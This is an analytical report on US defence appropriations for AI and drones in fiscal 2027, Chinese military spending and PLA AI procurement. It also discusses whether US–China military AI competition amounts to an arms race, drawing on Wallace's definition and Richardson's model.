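In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own defence bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), with nearly $1.1 trillion in annual funding. The bill is a draft for markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it, so it shows what the committee's Republican majority wants but does not bind anyone else.

Senate appropriators' main change was to fund through the annual budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had sought through reconciliation. They proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $2 billion for the task force that coordinates defences against drones, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The $3 billion would be more than 13 times the group's fiscal 2026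 budget but is under 6% of the Drone Dominance request. The committee also spread the drone money across the services instead of leaving it in one budget line.

The AI Arsenal would get little or nothing from this shift. Of the $69 billion, $40.6 billion goes to munitions contracts, $9.4 billion to Golden Dome and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, including drones and satellites. The AI Arsenal's computing alone would cost $46 billion.

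The committee also had no extra money to distribute. Its total is within $26 million of the administration's annual request, so the $92 billion it added for munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities must have come from cuts of a similar size elsewhere in that request. Anyone who wants the AI Arsenal in the annual budget will likewise have to say what to cut.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives three objections to one-time money. Companies invest in factories when they expect orders every year, so a single payment gives them only a weak reason to expand. Programmes that rely on reconciliation get no extension when Congress passes a continuing resolution. The Pentagon has also committed reconciliation money more slowly than annual appropriations. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law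 passed, it had committed only half of its share.

The last point is awkward for an administration that justifies its plans by the need for speed. Some delay is to be expected, because the Pentagon has several years to commit the money and data centres take time to plan. The appropriators also have a stake, because the armed services committees would write the defence part of a reconciliation bill and the appropriators would lose control over it.

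The Pentagon replies that reconciliation gives it the flexibility to make large one-time investments. This is partly convincing for the AI Arsenal. The government builds a data centre once and could reasonably pay for the building with one-time money, but it has to pay for electricity, staff and replacement chips every year. More than a quarter of the AI Arsenal request is already in an operations account. Drone Dominance fits one-time funding less well. If small drones change every few weeks, as Whitney says, the armed forces will have to keep buying new ones, and the operators they train will need pay and practice after the money runs out.

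### Where things stood in early December

The government has been running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. On 2 December Trump wrote that his $1.5 trillion defence request "cannot be cut!", but Congress had not yet agreed on totals for either defence or domestic spending, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Three days later Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for next year and would look for "different vehicles" to reach the same total, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. A bill passed outside reconciliation will need Democratic votes.

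At the same forum, Joe Courtney, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he expected another continuing resolution to last into March, with exemptions that let some urgent programmes spend more (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*). The White House has sent Congress a list of exemptions it wants. Defense Daily's headline on the list mentions munitions, Golden Dome and Trump's planned battleship, but not AI computing or drones.

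The NDAA was also unfinished. The Senate never voted on its committee's version because Democrats objected to the total and to the war in Iran, so staff began negotiating a compromise with the House in September. Rogers said the negotiations were still under way in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. The final act would settle whether Congress backs the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth wants.

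### What continues without the extra money

Without the AI Arsenal, $12.5 billion of the $58.5 billion remains in the annual request, or $9.6 billion if that figure includes the two smaller reconciliation items. That covers Maven, AI research and putting commercial models into daily use. About $21 billion more would go to drones and counter-drone systems outside Drone Dominance, such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. The Pentagon could therefore spend more than $30 billion on AI and drones if Congress passed the annual request unchanged, but it will get less under a continuing resolution.

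Some money from 2025 is also still available. Hegseth's original Drone Dominance programme, which shares its name with the new request, costs $1 billion and draws on the 2025 reconciliation law, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. It covers small attack drones and can go ahead even if Congress doesn't approve the $53.6 billion. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group concentrates on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats, according to testimony at a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), so funding for the larger craft is more at risk if the new request fails.

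Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that AI software has a different weakness. Commands buy most of their AI tools from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and fuel, and the war with Iran has drained those accounts. In June the White House asked for a supplemental with $67.1 billion for defence, including $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" but no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey wants Congress to add a specific line for it. He works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the armed forces, and he acknowledges the interest. His account is still useful because it shows how a tool that is popular with commanders can lose its funding to fuel and repairs.

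Michael has said that without the reconciliation money the Pentagon "won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". He suggested the Pentagon might favour cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. Hurst has acknowledged that some priorities may have to wait until fiscal 2028.

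## What China spends on its military and what AI it is buying

President Trump has justified his $1.5 trillion request partly by pointing to Chinese military spending, which he put at more than $4 trillion in a post on 2 December 2026. China's official defence budget for the year is $277 billion, and the main outside estimates are between a third and two-thirds higher. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of the money goes to AI. The best evidence comes from PLA notices inviting bids and announcing winners, which give a good idea of what the PLA wants and who supplies it but cover very little of the spending.

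### The official budget

China's 2025 defence budget was 1.78 trillion yuan, up 7.2%, compared with a 7% rise in 2026, according to China Daily. The armed forces spent all of it, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). The 2025 budget was worth about $250 billion at that year's exchange rate. In dollars, the 2026 budget is about 11% bigger rather than 7%, because the yuan has risen since.

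China's defence spending is rising steadily and much faster than the rest of the budget. The general budget, which covers most central and local spending apart from pensions and land-sale funds, grew by only 1% in 2025. The government planned to increase it by 4.4% in 2026, according to *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Zhang Xiaogang, a military spokesman, said in March that the government coordinates defence with economic growth and keeps the increases steady and reasonable, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

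Analysts told AFP that the 2026 funding would pay for higher salaries and training, among other things (Malay Mail, 2026). Corruption purges in the PLA do not seem to have held spending back. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) found no new constraint from them in 2025, when China's military spending rose for the 31st year running.

### What outside estimates add

SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, about a third more than the official figure. The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's military put true spending at 32% to 63% above what Beijing announces. Applying those percentages to the 2025 budget gives a range of about $330 billion to $410 billion, with SIPRI's estimate near the bottom.

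Analysts get these higher numbers by adding military costs that China pays from other budgets. These usually include the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force), the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers, and weapons research funded through science budgets or state companies. Analysts have to judge how much of each to count. For example, a rocket that launches both weather satellites and spy satellites is partly military, but outsiders cannot tell how large the military part is.

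Besides defence, the central government itself spent 244 billion yuan on public security and 388 billion on science and technology in 2025, according to the Finance Ministry's accounts. Counting all of that as military would put total military spending 35% above the official figure. Reaching the top of the Pentagon's range would require a good deal more from places such as local budgets and the accounts of state companies.

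The United States spent $954 billion in 2025 by SIPRI's count, 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024. The ratio fell partly because China spent more and partly because US spending dropped 7.5%. US spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. That drop in aid is weak evidence of any change in the balance of forces in the Pacific.

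### Purchasing power

SIPRI converts yuan into dollars at market exchange rates, which understates what China's military budget can buy. A Chinese private or shipyard welder earns far less than an American one, so the same amount of money pays for more soldiers and ships in China. If a dollar's worth of yuan bought twice as much there as a dollar does in the United States, China's $336 billion would be worth about $670 billion, or 70% of American spending. If it bought three times as much, the two countries' spending would be roughly equal.

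These multipliers are illustrative, and no single one fits a whole military budget. Labour and construction cost much less in China, but advanced computer chips do not, and smuggled ones may cost more. Military AI needs both engineers and chips, so the correction for AI is probably smaller than for infantry or warships. Purchasing power also matters less for imports, because foreign sellers want dollars.

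People who worry about China's build-up are therefore right that the headline spending ratio of 2.8 to 1 overstates the US advantage. The gap in what each country's money can buy is narrower and has been shrinking.

### The $4 trillion claim

Trump gave a much higher figure, writing that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies, on their Military", as quoted in Crosscheck's *Trump Overstates China's Military Spending by Over 10x in Defense Push* (2026). He did not explain where the number came from, according to Lebanon24's *ترامب يطالب الكونغرس بإقرار 1.5 تريليون دولار للإنفاق العسكري*. He warned that the United States would be in "a very precarious position" without the $1.5 trillion defence budget he was seeking, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027 to maintain military edge*.

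Four trillion dollars is about 12 times SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending and about 10 times the top of the Pentagon's range. It is also more than the $2.9 trillion that SIPRI estimates the whole world spent on its armed forces in 2025.

China could not hide a sum that large. Its entire general budget in 2025, including schools, hospitals and roads in every province, was 28.7 trillion yuan (roughly $4 trillion), which was 20.5% of the country's economic output by BOFIT's figures. Russia, in the fourth year of a full-scale war, spent 7.5% of its output on its military. Trump may have mistaken China's general budget for its military budget, but nothing he has said confirms this.

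"Including subsidies" could refer to the cheap loans from state banks, tax breaks, local government investment and research grants that Chinese defence companies can receive, most of which appear in no defence account. Sichuan Tengden, a private drone maker, took large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi and later sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. It is also one of the "little giants", small specialised firms that Beijing favours. The Finance Ministry awarded grants to more than 1,200 further such firms in 2025. Some of that money goes into weapons, though most of these firms make civilian goods.

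Even with a generous allowance for subsidies, China's total is far below Trump's figure. The top of the Pentagon's range is about 2.9 trillion yuan. Adding the whole 800 billion yuan that China raised in special bonds in 2025 for "major national strategies and security capacity-building", a category much wider than defence, brings the total to 3.7 trillion yuan, or about $520 billion. That is an eighth of Trump's figure. Even if the money bought three times as much as it would in America, it would be worth about $1.6 trillion. A fair comparison would also have to count American subsidies, such as the tax credits for chip factories.

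On SIPRI's figures, the $441 billion increase that the Pentagon wants is itself larger than everything China spent on its military in 2025.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

China's defence budget has no line for AI, but the PLA advertises many smaller purchases and publishes the names of the winners. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, then checked a sample by hand. They counted any purchase that supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, so the total includes virtual-reality trainers and data-storage systems as well as drones.

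The notices name 1,560 winning organisations, out of 3,789 that bid. The study concentrates on the 338 that won at least two contracts and sorts them into three groups:

| Type of supplier | Most frequent winner | Total value ($ million) | Average contract ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts | 242.9 | 747,000 |
| Companies that declare no state ownership | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts | 100.8 | 170,000 |
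| Universities and research institutes | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts | 43.4 | 161,000 |

Eleven of the 15 most frequent contract winners were state-owned companies or research bodies with long-standing defence ties. But companies that declare no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. One of them, Tengden, makes the TB-001, a drone that the Rocket Force has flown on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. It is one of the first complete weapons systems the PLA is known to have bought from outside the state sector.

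Some of these companies are less independent than they look. The speech-recognition company iFlytek sold its stake in iFlytek Digital in 2021, apparently to a group of its own executives. McFaul and colleagues expect many others to have informal ties to the state. They also found that private companies won about 61% of the contracts they bid for, close to the 63% for state companies, which suggests real competition. But each notice lists only the three strongest bids, so these rates leave out weaker losing bids.

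Universities that foreigners think of as civilian also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets to test drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian tracker of Chinese universities' defence links rates it "low risk".

The PLA bought more from May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The number of notices rose about 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their stated value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Full years can't be compared because the records for January to April 2023 are missing.

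### What the PLA asked for

Award notices contain little information about what a product does, but the requests that come before them contain more. Probasco and colleagues reviewed over 9,000 of these requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting.

Many requests were for decision-support systems. One was for software to predict how certain kinds of event would develop, and others were for tools that search news and social media for signs of unrest or political tension abroad. To help with battlefield decisions, the PLA also asked for a control system that could handle more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which would suit drone swarms. The researchers left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their work probably understates the PLA's interest in swarms.

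The PLA's sensing requests focused on the sea, where it most fears the US Navy. It requested AI that recognises submarines from sonar data, helps torpedoes home in on a target, and combines satellite, radar and video images to follow ships. Software has to distinguish a submarine from the ocean's normal background noise, so the PLA also requested models of salinity, temperature and underwater noise. Its satellite requests included algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit or detect a change in it.

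The most surprising requests concerned deception. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would let operators swap faces and generate false scenes with sound, using a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also asked for software to detect such fakes, and for portable deepfake equipment to use inside China, in Tibet. Several other requests were for tools that monitor phones, web browsing and online gambling, possibly among the PLA's own soldiers. China's military AI spending therefore includes a good deal of policing, which an American defence budget would not include.

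Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and her co-authors read this as a sign that the PLA is trying many things and expects some to fail. They found no request for a major weapons system.

### What the notices leave out

The 2,090 award notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, less than a thousandth of SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending in that period. The total leaves out classified purchases and contracts that the PLA negotiates privately with a single supplier, which is how it usually buys major weapons, so it should not be treated as the PLA's AI budget. A company that does well on a small public contract may also go on to win larger, unannounced ones.

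For the same reason, the $535.5 million is not comparable with the $58.5 billion that the Pentagon wants for AI and command networks, most of which is for computing. The Chinese figure adds up small contracts, typically worth a few hundred thousand dollars each. Chinese state companies may also be building military data centres without a public tender.

The PLA publishes these notices partly to attract companies that have never worked with it, so public tenders will tend to show more commercial suppliers and more experiments than the PLA's purchases as a whole. The large share of young private companies in the CSET data may partly reflect the researchers' reliance on public tenders.

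A request also records only what the buyer wanted, and the documents do not show whether the supplier delivered anything that worked. Other researchers cannot easily check how Probasco and her co-authors interpreted the requests, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

### Chinese language models

The PLA increasingly asks for commercial language models by name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, reports requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. A unit in Anhui province wanted DeepSeek built into a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. Other units wanted DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles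 and for propaganda.

The PLA seems to favour DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in only one. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Reuters could not verify every tender the foundation collected, so the smaller count is safer. The sums involved may be small, because DeepSeek's models are free to download. The PLA pays a contractor to install and adapt them, and it can do so without DeepSeek's help or consent.

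### How much the PLA depends on American chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China largely to slow the PLA down. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies connected to them in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a study for the data company WireScreen. According to The Wire China, PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, which the United States now restricts. Bidders ranged from established defence suppliers to firms with one employee. Some sellers hid American chips in servers they labelled as domestic.

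Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting chips. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the records do not establish whether the restricted chips ever arrived. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found firmer evidence of purchases, but by universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often part of large mixed orders, which makes them hard to spot. C4ADS argues that the buyers' academic status hides links to the military.

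Orders by the PLA itself also look modest. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen chips would fill two standard servers, which is enough to run and adapt an existing model but far too few to train a leading one. Another unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware from 2023 to 2026, though they cannot judge how much of this hardware the PLA uses. Many of the documents they reviewed require domestic technology instead.

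Nvidia calls it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and says China has enough chips of its own for military use "with millions to spare". Nvidia wants to sell to China, so it has an interest in saying this. Testimony published in June 2026 by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes much lower estimates of 2026 output, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for Huawei, China's main chip designer, and 6.9 million for the United States. The witness favours export controls, so he has the opposite interest. But even 62,000 is far more than the number in the PLA's public orders. If Beijing gave the military priority, Huawei could probably meet that demand, though China's civilian AI companies would get fewer chips.

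The PLA's dependence on Western chips is greater in the training of the AI models it uses. Developers trained more than 90% of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China. Even if the PLA runs DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, it still benefits from the American chips used to train them. McFaul and Bresnick therefore argue that limiting the chips available to Chinese companies would in time limit the PLA as well.

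The argument is sound for future models, but export controls cannot take back a model that the PLA has already downloaded, and today's models are probably good enough for translation and paperwork. Controls would matter more for cyberattacks and other demanding uses, where a better model makes a large difference. Chinese companies are also reducing their reliance on Nvidia. Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips, and Beijing has issued guidance to limit the use of foreign chips.

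The US government has not settled on a policy for exporting AI chips to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a licensing route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is more powerful than the H100s that the PLA laboratory had asked for seven months earlier. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department was tightening its rules again, and it issued guidance confirming that the 2023 controls cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

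## Whether this is an arms race, and what drives the spending

The Pentagon introduced its plan for AI computing with the words "To win the AI arms race". Several American analysts who worry about military AI think no such race exists, and on the usual definition they are right about the two countries' total military spending up to 2025. A few programmes look more like a race, because officials in each country have copied or hurried to match what the other built.

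### The sceptics' case

Paul Scharre has made the fullest argument against calling this an arms race. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, not a weapon, and that analysts cannot count it as they count ships. Michael Horowitz also compared AI to electricity in The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, saying "we don't talk about an electricity arms race".

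If that is right, the biggest gains will come from civilian uses. Scharre noted that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but grew only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. Military power followed that growth. Over several decades, how well a country's factories and hospitals use AI could matter more than the quality of its targeting software.

The money also looks too small for a race. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. Adding private investment would make the total far larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he put the military share at about 1%. "That's not an arms race," he said. "That's not even a priority." Judging by its spending,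 he thought the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter.

Scharre thinks the two countries are really competing over which military adopts AI better. He assumed that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, and that the US military is "charitably" five years behind the laboratories, perhaps ten. If so, a one-year lead in models does not help soldiers who will not get those models for years. He was speaking two months before GenAI.mil opened, so his five-year estimate may be out of date for office chatbots. He also thought it unclear which country is better at adoption.

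He still worries about the competition, which he prefers to call a security dilemma, and he fears what he calls an arms race in speed. Biologists use "arms race" for predators and prey that keep evolving in response to each other, with neither getting ahead. Armies could do the same by handing more decisions to machines, each because the other might. This would cost little, so it might hardly show up in a test based on budgets, which would easily pick up a race to build battleships.

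### Growth in spending

Scharre took his definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in two or more countries' military spending. The growth must come from the rivalry, not from domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. He also required the rivals to be roughly comparable in strength and to shape their policies around each other. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet these conditions. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually fast growth.

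Neither country passed this test up to 2025, on estimates by SIPRI that allow for inflation:

| Military spending | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Change in 2025 | −7.5% | +7.4% |
| Change from 2016 to 2025 | +11% | +62% |
| Average change per year, 2016–25 | +1.2% | +5.5% |
| Share of GDP in 2016 | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Share of GDP in 2025 | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Growth in China's military spending was slightly above Wallace's normal range, and the 2025 rise was the largest in a decade. But the spending has only kept pace with the economy.

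The fiscal 2027 request would raise the Pentagon's budget by 44% in one year before inflation, well past Wallace's threshold. The budget rose 17% in fiscal 2026, from $862 billion to $1,009 billion, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), although the Pentagon can spend the reconciliation money behind that rise over several years. But Wallace's definition requires both countries to pass the threshold, and China's official budget grew only 7% in 2026. If Congress passes the annual request without the reconciliation money, the Pentagon's increase will also fall below the threshold, at about 9% before inflation.

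Analysts could apply the test to AI and drones alone, much as historians of the Anglo-German naval race look at battleships. The results are dramatic, but anything new grows quickly from a small base. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the 240-fold increase requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group appears to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The value of the PLA's published AI contracts rose 12.5% between comparable parts of 2023 and 2024, which passes a 10% test, but the increase was only about $20 million.

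Scharre's 1% argument depends on whether Congress provides the one-time reconciliation money. If Congress funds the request in full, AI and command networks will take about 4% of the Pentagon's budget, or nearly 8% with Drone Dominance included. That would make AI a clear priority, though the Pentagon also wants $67.9 billion for missile defence outside the Golden Dome project and $71.4 billion for nuclear forces. Without the reconciliation money, about $12.5 billion remains for AI and command networks in an annual request of $1.1 trillion. That is 1.1%, close to Scharre's figure, though the match is rough because Bloomberg Government counted only research and development. Hegseth was still asking for reconciliation money in October, but on 5 December the White House budget director said the administration would look for other ways to reach the same total. Those would need Democratic votes,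 so Scharre's argument seems likely to hold through the year.

### Whom the spending is aimed at

Wallace wanted to exclude build-ups that a country would have carried out without its rival. The Pentagon's labels are a starting point for separating these out. Its budget overview lists $13.7 billion for deterring China, less than 1% of the request, with $11.7 billion for forces and exercises in the Indo-Pacific and $2 billion for Taiwan. That figure is far too low because it leaves out submarines and new fighters that the Pentagon would need in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon wants $102.2 billion for air power, partly to "pace our competitors".

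Other parts of the request have little to do with China, including $1.47 billion for military operations on the southern border and $605 million for National Guard troops in Washington, DC. The AI Arsenal is harder to classify, since the same computers could be used to plan a campaign in the Pacific or to process invoices.

The PLA's purchases also serve mixed purposes. Its requests for software that recognises submarines are plainly aimed at the US Navy, while the deepfake equipment for Tibet is for domestic use. SIPRI links China's overall spending to the goal of modernising the whole PLA by 2035, a goal Beijing would probably pursue with or without the US budget request for fiscal 2027.

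Both countries aim part of their spending at each other, but nobody can say how large that part is. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that arming against a rival can be rational even if the rival arms in return, for example when doing so deters an attack.

### Richardson's model of reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, began writing equations for arms races during that war. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the two that made him famous:

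- yearly change in A's arms = (k × B's arms) − (a × A's arms) + g
- yearly change in B's arms = (l × A's arms) − (b × B's arms) + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each state back. The terms g and h represent each state's own reasons to arm, which Richardson called grievances and which apply even if the rival has no arms.

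Suppose both states have a burden of 0.4 and own reasons of 10, and that "arms" means an index of military spending. If each reacts to the other at a strength of 0.2, both settle at 50. At that level the rival's spending pushes a state up by 10 a year (0.2 × 50) and its own reasons push it up by another 10, while the burden pulls it down by 20 (0.4 × 50). Stronger reactions raise the level at which the two settle, until they never settle at all:

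| Strength of reaction | Where each state's spending ends up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 100 |
| 0.4 | Rises by 10 every year without limit, if both start level |
| 0.5 | Rises faster every year |

An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 doubles spending, and a further increase of 0.1 removes any limit on it. Two governments could therefore move from a costly but stable rivalry to a runaway one without becoming much more nervous.

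A runaway race also requires both states to react to each other. Spending settles whenever the product of the two reactions is less than the product of the two burdens, which here is 0.16. An excitable state with a reaction of 0.6 and a calm one with 0.2 (product 0.12) would settle at 250 and 150. If the calm state did not react at all, spending could not spiral, however strongly the excitable one reacted. The risk of a spiral therefore depends on whether China responds to American budgets, as well as whether Washington responds to China's.

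The model also blurs the line Wallace drew between rivalry and domestic causes, because an increase that begins at home can still lead a rival to spend more. If both states start at 100 with a reaction of 0.3, and one state's own reasons for spending double from 10 to 20, perhaps because it is fighting a war elsewhere, its spending rises to about 157. Its rival's spending rises to about 143, although the rival's own reasons have not changed.

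These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates for the United States and China. Richardson tested his equations on the alliances of 1908–14, whose spending grew exponentially as he expected. But Smith points out that spending can grow in the same way if each country has a powerful arms industry, or if both are responding to a third country. Most surveys of later research have found little evidence of a stable relationship between rivals' spending. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 seemed to be the clearest example, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend on the researcher's choice of exchange rate and measure of spending.

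The available evidence suggests that each country reacts only weakly to the other's military budget, at least in total spending. If Washington responded strongly to Chinese budgets, US spending should have grown much more than 11% while China's grew 62%. If Beijing responded strongly to US budgets, China's military share of GDP should have changed. China set its 2026 budget two months after Trump first called for a $1.5 trillion defence budget, and the 7% rise was slightly smaller than the year before. This is only suggestive, because Chinese officials had probably drafted the budget before Trump's announcement and may have doubted that Congress would agree, and the official total leaves out some military research.

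### Where each side has reacted to the other

Individual programmes provide better evidence that one country is reacting to the other. At the Beijing parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed drones that can fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Three US officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon concluded its own programme for such aircraft was behind and pressed defence companies to hurry. In March 2026, Anduril began making its Fury drone, which looks similar to the Chinese ones, at a factory near Columbus, Ohio. One defence official said production started three months early as part of an effort to close the gap.

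This is the clearest case of action and reaction so far, though it rests on anonymous officials, who may have their own reasons to describe a gap. The programme must have been under way before the parade, because designing a combat aircraft and building a factory for it takes more than six months. The parade may still account for the three months and for some of the enthusiasm in Washington.

Chinese planners have responded to American programmes as well. Emelia Probasco told The New York Times that the PLA was trying to replicate the Joint Fires Network, which could let a drone on one side of the world cue a strike from the other. She suspected that China already had something like the Maven Smart System. Chinese military researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems, according to Baptista (2026) in the Reuters report *Chinese military researchers tap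 US AI models to train defense systems*.

However, Chinese planners might want a network like the American one because it works, not because they feel threatened. Armies borrow good ideas from allies as well as enemies. Richardson's reaction term describes a response to a rival's strength, so a state that feels threatened will want more when its rival gets more. If China were only imitating, it would stop once it had the tool. The procurement notices are consistent with either motive.

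Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven in its early years, told The New York Times that the United States and China risk an "escalatory spiral" and could field unsafe systems because "we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us". Such suspicion would make each country react more strongly than the other's visible weapons justify.

China's neighbours have also reacted by raising their total military spending. Taiwan raised its spending by 14% in 2025, its largest rise since at least 1988, and Japan raised its own by 9.7%. SIPRI links Taiwan's increase to more complex PLA exercises around the island, and Japan's build-up to concern about China and North Korea. Even here the motives are mixed, because Trump had also called on Taiwan to spend 10% of its GDP on defence.

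### Other reasons to spend

The United States and China drew the same lesson from the war in Ukraine, where troops turned hobbyists' racing drones into weapons that eventually became more lethal than artillery. Ukraine has also recently begun sharing its battlefield data with Palantir and other companies. Kempkey and colleagues judge that such wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing what works and spreading it. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share lessons. The war therefore drives the competition partly from outside the US–China rivalry and partly by creating new fears within it.

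The war with Iran has affected what the Pentagon wants to buy. It asked for $52.9 billion for twelve types of critical munitions, nearly as much as it requested for AI and command networks. In April officials also expected to send Congress a separate request to refill weapons stocks and repair bases, which earlier reports had put at $200 billion or more, according to WRTV's *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. In June the White House asked for about a third of that. But the war cannot be the reason for the $1.5 trillion total, because Trump named that figure in January, before the war began in February.

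Officials often cite both China and Iran as reasons for the spending. When Emil Michael told senators in May that Directive 3000.09 needed updating, he mentioned what "the adversary" could do and also "the lessons we learned in Iran". He wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and he hoped that interceptors in space could destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, as The Cipher Brief reported. The budget does not separate these motives either.

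Much of the technology would exist without any military rivalry. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, argues that profit drives innovation in AI and that the leading companies are not building weapons. The second claim is less true than it was. Michael told the same hearing that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to let the Pentagon put their products to any lawful use. Still, when companies across the economy are buying chips and language models, a government has an ordinary reason to buy them too, just as it once bought computers.

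Companies also have an interest in how officials see China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States. The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, roughly 31% a year on average. The lobbying may have contributed to the increase, but Transformer does not show how much, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI after Project Maven. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argues that AI weapons could deter wars between great powers if both sides know what the machines can do, and he may be right even though his company sells them.

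Politicians also benefit from the idea of a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) starts with civilian policy, where Trump withdrew Biden's basic safety reporting rules for AI companies, then published an action plan called "Winning the Race" that promised to remove barriers to innovation. The defence total also looks more political than strategic. Trump announced a round number in January, and the Pentagon published the details in April. Planners responding closely to Chinese forces would more likely have listed what they needed first and added it up afterwards.

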